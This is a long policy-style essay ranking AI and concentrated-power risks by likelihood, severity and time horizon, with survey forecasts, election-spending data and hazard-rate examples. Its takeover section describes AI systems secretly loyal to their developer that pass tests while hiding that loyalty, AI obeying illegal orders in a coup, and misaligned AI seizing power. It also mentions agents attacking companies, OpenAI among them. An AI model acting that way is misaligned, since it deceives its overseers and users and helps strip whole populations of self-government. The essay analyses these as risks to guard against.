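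A lack of information does not fully explain the disagreement over AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who held opposing views. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but no forecaster has a track record on unprecedented events.

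Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and weaker labour rights. That is a reason to take present harms seriously, but it is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The sceptics' case is strongest against high probabilities of extinction within a few years, and much weaker against the likelihood of a disaster that kills dozens of people or costs $100 billion. Superforecasters consider such a disaster even more likely than the experts do.

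### Likelihood and severity at the three horizons

The probabilities in the table are cumulative, so each includes the years before it. The surveys use their own dates, which the table keeps.

| Harm and severity | Short term, to late 2028 | Medium term, to late 2036 | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | No estimate to 2028; about 16% by 2031 | About 31% by 2035 | 62% by 2050 |
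| AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks that cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | No estimate to 2028; 21% by late 2030, or 12% with practical safeguards | No estimate | No estimate |
| Misaligned AI that causes harm on the same scale | No estimate to 2028; about 17% by late 2030, or 9% with practical safeguards | No estimate | No estimate |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | No estimate to 2028; 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid | No estimate | 1% (slow) or 5% (rapid) by 2050; 2% or 10% by 2100 |
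| Human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | No survey estimate | No survey estimate; Hubinger puts extinction above 10% within ten years | 0.12% (sceptics) or 20% (worried experts) by 2100; median of 5% in the 2023 survey, with no deadline |

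## How a few wealthy people could gain unchecked power

Very rich people could escape outside checks by buying political influence, by owning infrastructure that governments depend on, or by using AI to take over a state. Technology donors already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on American elections, with mixed results. Private ownership of satellites may already have changed the outcome of one battle. Nobody has taken over a country with AI, and today's systems are probably not capable or obedient enough for it. But a successful takeover could end self-government in that country for a long time.

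### Whose wishes American policy follows

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whether ordinary Americans influence policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which side interest groups took.

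In results reprinted by Bashir (2015), Gilens and Page first looked at one group at a time and found that support from either income group made a policy change more likely. The coefficient, which measures how strongly the outcome moves with a group's support, was 0.64 for average citizens and 0.81 for the affluent. They then put both income groups and the interest groups into one model, to see whether each group's support still mattered with the others' held constant. The coefficient for the affluent fell only slightly, to 0.76, but the one for average citizens fell to 0.03. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Several news outlets went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

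Bashir objects that the two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose support matters. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey errors, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. When he simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, over half that of the affluent, the method still put it near zero in more than 20 per cent of trials. He also found that average citizens got their way on 47 per cent of the 185 questions on which the two groups took opposite sides.

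Gilens (2016) replied that the simulation is flawed and that the correlation is no reason to think the results are biased. He has a point about the correlation, because correlated predictors normally make estimates less precise without pushing them in one direction. Whether Gilens and Page reported large enough margins of error is still in dispute. The 47 per cent is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that average citizens have influence. When the groups disagreed, average citizens preferred the status quo more often, and about two thirds of all the proposals failed, so they may often have won by default.

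In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens distinguishes influencing a policy from agreeing with it, since middle-income people can get what they want simply because richer people want it too. The political scientist Peter Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, agrees that both groups fairly often get the policies they favour, but thinks Gilens underestimates how well this overlap represents middle-income people.

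Enns raises a further statistical problem in an exchange on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026). It is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining two sets of data hides a pattern that exists in each. These invented numbers show how that could happen:

| Type of proposal | Support among poorer people | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
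|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The affluent like it more | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Poorer people like it more | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Poorer people like it more | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Within each type, a proposal's chance of adoption is 10 points higher when support among poorer people is 20 points higher. With the types combined, the average chance is 40 per cent at every level of poorer people's support, so they seem to have no influence. But the same example supports Gelman's doubt that the original conclusion was so wrong. When 60 per cent of the affluent support a proposal, its chance is 40 per cent whether 40 or 80 per cent of poorer people support it. Enns accepts that proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do, but he thinks any such advantage works through a completely different mechanism.

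His simplest criticism is the most important one for concentrated private power. In these studies, "affluent" means roughly the top fifth of earners, which could include a dentist. The data also end in 2002, eight years before court rulings allowed unlimited donations to super PACs, political committees that can spend as much as they like on elections but can't give money to candidates. The studies are therefore decent evidence that better-off Americans get more from their government, but very weak evidence about what a billionaire can get.

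### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) looks for what democracies have in common when their leaders dismantle them from within. It identifies 23 periods when this happened, in 22 countries, between 1995 and 2020. In each, the government weakened the courts or legislature that could restrain it and made it harder for voters, journalists or civil groups to hold it to account.

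More unequal countries were more likely to be in a period of erosion. The model puts the chance that erosion is under way in any given year at 4 per cent for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4 per cent for one as unequal as the United States and 31 per cent for South Africa. Since the periods lasted nine years on average, 8.4 per cent corresponds very roughly to a 1 per cent chance of a new one starting each year (the hazard rate).

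The association held in more than 100 versions of the model. It also held when Rau and Stokes compared each country with itself over time, so fixed national traits such as geography or colonial history can't explain all of it. But something that changes, such as a long economic slump, could cause both inequality and erosion. The ratings of courts and elections come from expert surveys, which some political scientists distrust. Rau and Stokes also say the exact mechanism needs more research.

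They think inequality most likely erodes democracy by making people resentful and dividing them by party, so that voters elect a leader who attacks institutions they no longer trust. A rich elite may therefore make a country easier to take over, even if the rich don't take it over themselves. Incomes even became more equal under two such leaders, Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, while both eroded democracy. The wealth share of the richest 1 per cent predicted democratic erosion only marginally better than other measures did.

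### Technology money in the 2026 midterms

Elon Musk gave $486 million to political committees for the November 2026 midterm elections, more than anyone else and nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024. Yet only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). At least $215 million supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who got just under 43 per cent of the vote.

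Money can pass through several groups before it reaches a race. *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Barrett, 2026) describes how Musk gave the main Republican super PAC for the Senate $75 million and then $83 million in September. The day after each donation, the super PAC gave the same amount to a group supporting Paxton. The filings don't prove that these were the same dollars, but voters readily made the connection. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, campaigned against the large amount of outside money.

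Other technology donors spent less. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman also fund Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation of AI. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by the group's political arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

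These win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Musk put most of his money into hard contests in a year when Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate. To measure what the spending achieved, one would have to know how the candidates would have done without it.

The Democratic primary in upper Manhattan is more informative, because the two AI networks spent heavily on opposite sides. Leading the Future put $8 million towards defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, though a single race can't show how often that happens. Other legislators may still have learned that writing an AI law can bring an $8 million campaign against them, and counting election wins would miss any votes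 they don't cast for that reason.

Musk's spending in 2024 seems to have bought much more. He spent over $290 million, mostly to help elect Donald Trump, and then got a leading role in cutting the federal government through the new Department of Government Efficiency. *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, 2025) reports that the money helped him secure unprecedented access. That access depended on Trump's victory and continued goodwill, and Musk is now a former adviser.

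The cost will not stop Musk from trying again. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Humiliated as $500M Midterm Gamble Backfires* (2026) cites Forbes' estimate that his fortune was $901.7 billion in early November, so he spent about 0.05 per cent of it on the midterms. One per cent would be about $9 billion, over 18 times as much.

Political defeat could cost Musk more than his donations did. His companies need Texas to make decisions on electricity, water, permits and taxes, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned against generous subsidies for companies. Shares in SpaceX and Tesla fell by more than 3 per cent the day after the election, according to Barrett, while the wider market rose. If most of Musk's fortune is in those shares, he lost tens of billions of dollars on paper.

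### Starlink and other infrastructure

An owner of infrastructure can gain power over a government without winning an election, but only if the government needs the service, can't replace it quickly and can't stop the owner from withdrawing it. Starlink in Ukraine is the best test because it has met the first two conditions for years.

Ukraine had no legal way to prevent either the reported cut in Starlink coverage around Kherson in 2022 or the speed limit of October 2026. It hardly matters to Ukraine whether Musk or the US government set the speed limit, since Ukraine had no say in either case.

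Musk has more power over Ukraine than over the United States. The US government licenses SpaceX's launches and satellites, buys its services and could take the company to an American court. Ukraine's government has none of this leverage. A small country that relies on a foreign owner's services is in the weakest position, even if the owner is well regulated at home.

An owner can also benefit without switching the service off. A minister who fears losing it may drop an investigation or a tax, and the public might never find out why.

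Governments can better protect themselves against losing access to cloud computing (computers and storage rented over the internet), because several companies sell similar services and a second provider can hold copies of essential data. But moving a whole tax system or hospital network would take far longer than a provider's owner needs to suspend an account.

AI models create a subtler dependence. If officials use one company's model to draft rules or decide which cases to investigate, its owner could change the advice without interrupting the service. A slight bias across thousands of answers might go unnoticed for years. A government can avoid some of this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be somewhat less capable.

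### Who holds the wealth and the computing power

Musk is unusually wealthy even among billionaires, and he controls SpaceX, Tesla, the social media platform X and an AI developer. In August 2026, SpaceX and Tesla chose Grimes County in Texas for a chip factory called Terafab. Barrett reports that the first phase is projected to cost $55 billion and the whole project up to $119 billion. This projected spending doesn't guarantee chip-making capacity, but if the factory succeeds, Musk would have a large say over the satellites, the AI models and the chips that run them.

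No public register lists the owners of the world's AI chips, so it is hard to say who holds AI computing capacity as a whole. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest data centres and rent computing power to others, including AI developers. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia makes far more AI chips than Huawei.

When a few companies hold most of the capacity, that power belongs to individuals only if other shareholders can't remove them. Microsoft's shareholders can replace its board, which can dismiss the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't remove him. Market shares don't show which companies are controlled by one person.

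### How a small group could seize a state with AI

Rulers have always needed many people to obey them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that this protects the public because soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that harms the communities they come from risks being overthrown. Mass protest also restrains rulers. AI could weaken both restraints if it does the work of soldiers, police and informers, or predicts unrest early enough for rulers to stop it.

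*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only him, and these systems would carry out illegal orders that a human officer might refuse.

A developer could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him. They would behave normally in tests and for their buyers, which might include an army, but serve the developer when he needed them. If his company used these systems to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

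The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model before anyone outside has it. Without oversight, they start to use it for their own ends. The model could do the work of a large expert staff in planning, hacking and weapons design, without the risk that employees would resign or go to the press.

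*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of takeover: a group takes control of the existing armed forces, a private group builds its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks on his power. Rich owners could attempt the first two themselves or help an elected leader with the third.

### Whether the premises hold

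AI would first have to do the jobs of people who might refuse to help a small group seize power. It can't yet. Armies still rely on people to supply, repair and command almost everything, and even the best AI agents often fail at long software tasks. But a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. Controlling communications, a few key buildings and the military command system might be enough for the first days, so the danger could begin well before AI can replace most soldiers.

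The systems would also have to obey the plotters reliably. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been too unreliable to use in a coup, but such unreliability is only partly reassuring. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *AI-enabled coups*, argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their systems and couldn't easily use people to control them.

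Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, the way human officers can refuse. This would stop an outsider or a dishonest customer, but it would be much weaker against an executive who controls the training and can order a version that doesn't refuse.

Hidden loyalty is harder to achieve, because someone would have to alter a model without colleagues noticing, and the change would have to survive updates and the buyer's own tests. An army that bought from several developers would be harder to capture this way. But OpenAI was slow to notice the attack by its own agents, so a company's own monitoring isn't a dependable safeguard. Outside inspection of how a company trains its models would be a better safeguard.

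Exclusive access to an AI system gives a decisive advantage only if nobody else has a comparable one. The evidence so far mostly suggests that others would have one, because rival companies' models and open-weight models have followed closely behind the best models at hacking.

That could change if AI speeds up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that is further along the same growth curve as everyone else. If capability doubles every year, a leader who is one year ahead will always be twice as capable as its rival. Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, then three, then one and a half. After 22.5 months the leader has reached 16 times its starting level, while the rival, 10.5 months into the same path, hasn't doubled once. Limits on chips and electricity would stop this acceleration at some point, possibly before the gap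 became decisive.

A company could also try to make a temporary lead permanent by legal means. The same paper mentions filing patents on an unprecedented scale and shaping regulation while it still has the influence to do so. This would require no soldiers and would leave elections in place, so it would be harder to recognise as a seizure of power.

Finally, the group would need to survive the state's response. A government that learned of the plan early could arrest the plotters or cut electricity to their data centres. An attempt by a private company would therefore depend heavily on surprise or on allies inside the government.

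### What holds private power back

Billionaires don't command armies, and courts can fine them, seize their assets or send them to prison. Competition authorities can break up their companies. After the midterms, some Democrats promised to investigate Musk's businesses. Their party will control both chambers of Congress, which Musk had failed to prevent despite making the largest donations of any cycle.

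These checks work only if officials are willing and able to use them. Antitrust cases can take years, which is too slow to stop an AI lead that might become decisive within months. A government that relies on a single supplier also harms itself when it punishes that supplier, so spare capacity and alternative suppliers matter as much as the law.

Rich people also restrain each other. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, opposed Andreessen and Brockman's network over AI rules. Amodei also counts AI companies among those that might seize power. But rivals don't check each other where their interests agree. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from technology donors, so voters who want much less AI can't rely on either.

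Failed attempts to buy influence are evidence against the idea that money controls politics. Musk-backed groups also spent more than $21 million on a Wisconsin court election in 2025 and lost, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). But in each case the donor had to win an election under existing rules, so these failures provide no evidence about what would happen if an owner could withhold a vital service or didn't need voters at all.

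### Private power and presidential power

Some analysts think elected leaders are the greater danger. Eurasia Group ranked Trump's effort to dismantle checks on his power as the top risk of 2026, and Rau and Stokes consider power-hungry presidents and prime ministers a greater threat to democracy today than military coups.

One way to separate presidential from private power is to ask who can overrule whom. Trump gave Musk his role in Washington and could end it. Trump also persuaded Nvidia's board to take back its chief executive. The president had more power in both cases, but at Kherson, if Reuters' account is right, Musk decided by himself.

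A president starts with far more of what a takeover requires than a billionaire does, including legal command of the armed forces and police. AI systems that obey him alone could also be more dangerous than ones that obey a billionaire, because they would replace people who might refuse his orders. But a president's term ends and voters can turn against his party, while an owner may control the same company for 40 years.

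Political and private power can also combine. A president could give a company contracts and protection, and its owner could supply money, surveillance or AI systems loyal to the president. Each would make the other harder to remove. Ranking the two as unrelated dangers would leave out this case.

### Likelihood and severity at the three horizons

Few probabilities have been published for this threat. The figures from Rau and Stokes concern democratic erosion by elected leaders, so they don't apply to a takeover by private owners. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because the conditions aren't independent. An AI capable enough to replace soldiers would probably also help its owner keep the plan secret and stay ahead of rivals. Four conditions with an even chance each would have a joint probability of about 6 per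 cent if they were independent.

The last row of the table is there for comparison and is not a form of private power.

| Harm | Severity | Short term, to late 2028 | Medium term, to late 2036 | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors override voters' wishes on policy | Partial loss of self-government; no estimate of its size | Heavy spending is already happening; its effect on policy is uncertain | No estimate | No estimate |
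| An owner withholds infrastructure that a government needs | So far, lost drones and possibly a failed encirclement; worse if more services depend on one owner | Reported in Ukraine in 2022 and 2026, with Musk's responsibility disputed; no estimate of how often it will recur | No estimate | No estimate |
| A private group takes over a state with AI | Loss of self-government for a whole country, possibly lasting | No estimate; current AI can't replace most soldiers and officials | No estimate | No estimate |
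| An elected leader erodes democracy | Weaker courts, press and elections | 8.4% chance that erosion is under way in any given year, for a country as unequal as the US | No estimate | No estimate |

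## How the order changes with the time horizon

A ranking can change with its time horizon even if every estimate behind it stays the same. A danger that is already substantial may lead over two years, and one that starts small and grows may overtake it later. This may partly explain why AI ranked 30th over two years but 5th over ten in the World Economic Forum's survey.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

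The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which an event occurs at time t, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short interval dt, the chance that it happens is h(t) × dt. *Hazard functions*, Breheny's lecture slides from the University of Iowa, uses American deaths in 1960 as an example. Few people died at 100, because few lived that long, but people who reached 100 had a much higher hazard rate than people of 60.

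To find the probability over a longer period, let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by time t. For it still not to have happened a moment later, people must have avoided it until t and then avoid it during dt:

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t) dt)

S therefore falls at the rate h(t) × S(t), which is the same as saying that its logarithm falls at the rate h(t):

d log S(t) / dt = −h(t)

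At the start the event has not happened, so S(0) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. Adding up the hazard from now until T years ahead gives log S(T) = −∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt. The probability of the event within T years is 1 − S(T), or

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

With a constant rate h, the probability of at least one event in T years is 1 − exp(−hT). A rate of 3 per cent a year gives 59.3 per cent over 30 years. Multiplying 3 by 30 gives 90 per cent, which is too high because it keeps adding the chance of a first event after one has already happened. *Key Functions in Survival Analysis* notes that a hazard rate can take any value from zero upwards, so it isn't a probability. A constant rate of 2 a year, for example, means an average wait of six months.

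The formula suits harms whose first occurrence matters most, such as a war over Taiwan or the takeover of a state. It is of little use for trade restrictions, which are already in force and keep changing.

### Three invented threats

The rates in this example are invented, and X, Y and Z don't stand for chip competition, advanced AI or concentrated private power.

| Threat | Hazard rate | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
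|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3% a year throughout | **5.8%** | 25.9% | 59.3% |
| Y | 1% a year for two years, then 5% | 2.0% | **34.3%** | 75.8% |
| Z | 2% a year for ten years, then 8% | 3.9% | 18.1% | **83.5%** |

Over ten years, Y's cumulative hazard is 2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.42, so its probability is 1 − exp(−0.42), or 34.3 per cent.

X is the most likely threat over horizons of less than four years, Y over horizons from four to about 17 years, and Z over longer ones. Someone looking 15 years ahead would therefore name Y, and someone looking 20 years ahead would name Z, even though they agree about every rate.

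These rankings are based on likelihood alone. If Z did twice as much damage as X or Y, it would have the highest expected harm at all three horizons. A large enough difference in severity can therefore outweigh the effect of the horizon.

The formula can also convert published probabilities into annual rates. For an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the probabilities given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a rate of 3 to 4 per cent a year until 2031, 5 per cent until 2035 and 4 per cent after that. Because the rate hardly changes, this kind of disaster gives little reason to rank AI much higher over ten years than over two.

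The pattern is different for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is slow, the experts' figures imply an annual risk of about 0.02 per cent until 2030 and 0.05 per cent from then until 2050. If progress is rapid, the annual risk is highest at the start, at about 0.25 per cent, and falls to about 0.1 per cent after 2050. Calling AI a long-term danger therefore makes more sense for someone who expects slow progress. These rates are rough because they come from median answers to separate questions, which together may not match any single expert's views.

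The American officials' account of Taiwan resembles Y, with a lower risk before 2028 and possibly a higher one afterwards, but the officials gave no rates.

### Severity, adaptation and slow change

The same event can do more damage if it happens later. One scenario in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in a world where both sides have swarms of AI-controlled drones and new biological weapons. Commanders have handed so many decisions to AI that they can't stop the war once it starts. Martin gives this war 9 out of 10 for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe, and 4 out of 10 for plausibility. He says these scores are first intuitions, and they apply to an imagined world some ten to twenty years ahead. Still, the $10 trillion estimate for a war over Taiwan assumes roughly today's weapons, so it may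 not hold for a later war.

People also adapt, which can lower both the hazard rate and the damage. A chip shortage in 2036 would hurt less if factories elsewhere could make the same chips. Martin thinks cyberattacks could become less dangerous if AI got better at protecting computer systems than at breaking into them. But attackers adapt too, so the risk may not fall over a long horizon.

Slow conditions don't fit the formula well. If a government relies more on one owner every year, there may be no day on which the country loses its self-government. It may be better to add up the harm over time. Suppose a condition does one unit of harm in the first year, two in the second and so on. The total is 3 units after two years, 55 after ten and 465 after thirty. If X does 100 units of harm when it happens, its expected harm over the same periods is 5.8, 25.9 and 59.3 units. The slow condition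 is less harmful over two years but far more harmful over thirty. That result assumes the condition gets steadily worse, and a new competitor or a new government could reverse the trend.

One of Martin's other scenarios, "Unchallengeable Monopoly", describes this kind of change, with a company using its early lead in AI to suppress competitors, manipulate the media and avoid regulation. Martin considers it more likely than most of his scenarios because it looks like a pessimistic continuation of current trends. He rates it and similar scenarios as less severe than war, partly because he sees no single point of failure that would lead to an existential catastrophe. His scale measures only the chance of such a catastrophe, so a scenario in which a country loses much of its self-government could still get a low score.

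### When harm arrives and when action must begin

The date of a harm is different from the last date on which people can start to prevent it. If protection takes L years to prepare, it must begin at least L years before the harm:

latest start = date of harm − time needed to prepare

Suppose a country expects a chip shortage in late 2028 and can build up a stock of chips in six months. It can wait until spring 2028 to start. If it also expects a longer blockade in 2036, for which it needs new factories that take nine years to plan, build and bring into full production, it must start on those in 2027, so it has to act on the later harm first.

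The dates of real harms are uncertain, so it is more useful to ask how much a delay adds to the risk. Suppose protection against X takes one year to prepare and protection against Z takes ten, and that each works perfectly once it is ready. The chance that the harm comes first is then:

| Threat | Preparation time | Start now | Start in five years | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 year | 3.0% | 16.5% | 13.5 points |
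| Z | 10 years | 18.1% | 45.1% | 27.0 points |

A government that could start only one programme now would prevent more harm by starting with Z, even though X is more likely over both the next two years and the next ten. This assumes that the two harms are equally bad and the two programmes cost the same.

Governments may also have reason to wait, because early protection can target the wrong danger, especially when technology changes quickly, and they may learn which measures work. Waiting makes sense if they are likely to learn this before the deadline for acting. The argument is weak for chip factories, which governments already know take years to build, but stronger for detailed rules on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

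The deadline for limiting concentrated private power may pass unnoticed. Lawmakers have to pass a law limiting one owner's control over essential services while they can still risk opposing him. That deadline could come years before he uses his power openly, so if they wait for clear evidence of harm, they could be too late.

### Sullivan's case for starting with near-term risks

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, argued in 2025 for working on concrete risks first. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he sorted the effects of AI into security, economic, social and existential questions. The security risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and a rival's military advantage. He counted lost jobs and the concentration of wealth and power among the economic risks, and misinformation and alienation among the social ones. He wanted to identify each risk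 precisely and act only if government could reduce it.

Sullivan considered the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment", though he said he took them seriously. People disagree much less about the other risks, so they can agree on rules sooner. He argued that by doing this work, officials and technology experts would "build muscles" for handling more extreme dangers later. He also thought it was too early to write detailed rules, because nobody knew how fast the technology would develop. He preferred to prepare tools that Congress or the president could use when needed.

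The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that this depends on how much time is left, because one AI company might set off an intelligence explosion within two or three years. Sullivan replied that he considered this possible and had discussed that forecast with many technology experts. He said that even if it came true, specific work on known risks would leave the government with better policy tools and a better understanding of the problem.

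The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025. In November 2026, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025) warns that AI could compress decades of research into a few years, too fast for safety rules and oversight to keep up. If so, a government that needs five years to build its capacity would be too late.

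But very short timelines also leave little time for direct work on extreme risks. Labenz said there was probably not much he could do if an intelligence explosion came that soon, so he mostly planned for longer timelines. His objection matters most if there is enough time for direct work on extreme risks but not enough to learn skills elsewhere first and then apply them to those risks.

How well those skills carry over depends on the work. Investigators who trace an AI agent's attack on a company also learn how to detect an agent that has escaped its operators. Better unemployment insurance is worthwhile, but it does little to help anyone shut down a dangerous system. Sullivan's argument is therefore convincing for cyber defence and incident reporting, but much less so for the economic and social risks he raises.

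His own view of Congress is another problem for the argument. He said Congress tends to act on complex subjects only after real-world harm, as it did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, near-term work may not build much capacity until something has gone badly wrong.

Some of that capacity began to appear after the AI incidents of 2026. At its first meeting, the White House's Super Intelligence Force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. No one yet knows whether these committees can handle a serious incident.

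Slower AI development would give institutions more time. Amodei called on his own industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within an hour, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Rivalry with China makes slowing down harder. Sullivan told a Harvard forum in October that China wasn't ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He still expected some diplomacy between the two countries, and warned that racing each other could leave both unwilling to take safety measures.

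### The Center on Long-Term Risk's sorting of AI misuse

Martin wrote his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI. He assessed eight military technologies that AI could improve, asking nine questions about each, including whether it needs new hardware, whether anyone could defend against it, and whether it could start or escalate a war. He then sorted the technologies into periods by when AI might make them dangerous. These periods start from the report's publication in October 2024 and differ from the horizons used here.

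| Period | Technologies | Main reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Near term: within 5 years | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | They depend mostly on software, and the necessary equipment already exists |
| Intermediate: more than 5 years | Autonomous drones, automated strategic command, faster weapons research | Armies take years to develop, buy and test new systems |
| Long term: 10 to 30 years | Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons, orbital weapons | They need difficult advances in science and manufacturing |

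The evidence since then supports placing cyberattacks early, because AI agents can now take over a poorly defended network by themselves. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, since beginners in the laboratory trial gained no clear advantage from AI.

Martin lists several developments that would change the order. Faster progress in robotics would bring forward the risks from drones and automated weapons research. Cyberattacks would matter less if automated defence improved faster than attack. A shortage of good biological data could delay AI-designed pathogens, while a route from protein design to nanotechnology could make nanoweapons a near-term risk.

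Martin thinks war is the greatest misuse threat overall, because history has examples of very destructive wars and he can already see how particular AI technologies might contribute to one. This reasoning may favour familiar dangers, since a new kind of harm has no historical record. He also leaves out AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, so his sorting can't show when loss of control would become the greater danger.

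The sorting doesn't determine when to act either. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a summary of the report, argues that early regulation is important because many of the most dangerous capabilities may come before AI transforms the whole economy. Some long-term weapons could also need early action, because a treaty against them might take many years to negotiate and would be easier to agree on before any army had them.

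### Whether to discount future harm

Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At an annual discount rate of r, a loss t years ahead counts for exp(−rt) of its full size. At 3 per cent, a loss in 30 years counts for about 41 per cent.

This can change a ranking. Suppose that X, Y and Z would each do 100 units of harm, whenever they happened. Over 30 years, their expected harm in today's terms would be:

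| Threat | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 59.3 | 41.7 | 34.1 |
| Y | 75.8 | 53.5 | **43.5** |
| Z | **83.5** | **55.0** | 42.7 |

Z comes first without discounting, but Y overtakes it once the rate is slightly above 4 per cent.

Whether a discount is justified depends on the reason for it. Economists often split the rate into two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. δ is pure time preference, or giving less weight to a harm just because it comes later. With g at 2 per cent a year, η at 1 and δ at 1 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent.

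Discounting future losses because of economic growth is reasonable for lost output. If people in 2056 are much richer, losing $1,000 will hurt them less than it would hurt people now. But being richer doesn't make it less bad to be killed or to lose the vote. The argument also fails for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to be richer.

Pure time preference is harder to defend. At 1 per cent a year, 100 deaths a century from now count for less than 37 deaths today, simply because the victims live later. Some philosophers reply that people have stronger duties to those alive now. Another defence is that without a discount, a tiny benefit to every future generation could justify almost any sacrifice today. This second argument is a good reason to limit how much one generation must give up, but it doesn't show that later deaths are less bad.

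The hazard rate for a harm in 2056 already accounts for the chance that it never happens. Uncertainty about the future is sometimes given as a third reason for discounting, but a further discount for that chance would count it twice.

It makes sense to discount lost output but not deaths or the loss of self-government. Discounting hardly affects the economic cost of a war over Taiwan in the next few years, but it matters much more for a lasting takeover by a small group using AI. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, a century without self-government counts as about 32 years, and a permanent loss counts as only about 33.

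## Whether the harm can be stopped or undone

Miles Taylor, who was chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security in the first Trump administration and later worked on security strategy at Google, ranks AI-related dangers by whether people can stop them. In *AI and the Collapse of State Power*, a May 2026 interview on the Hidden Forces podcast, he asked whether each danger has a "kill switch" in the worst case.

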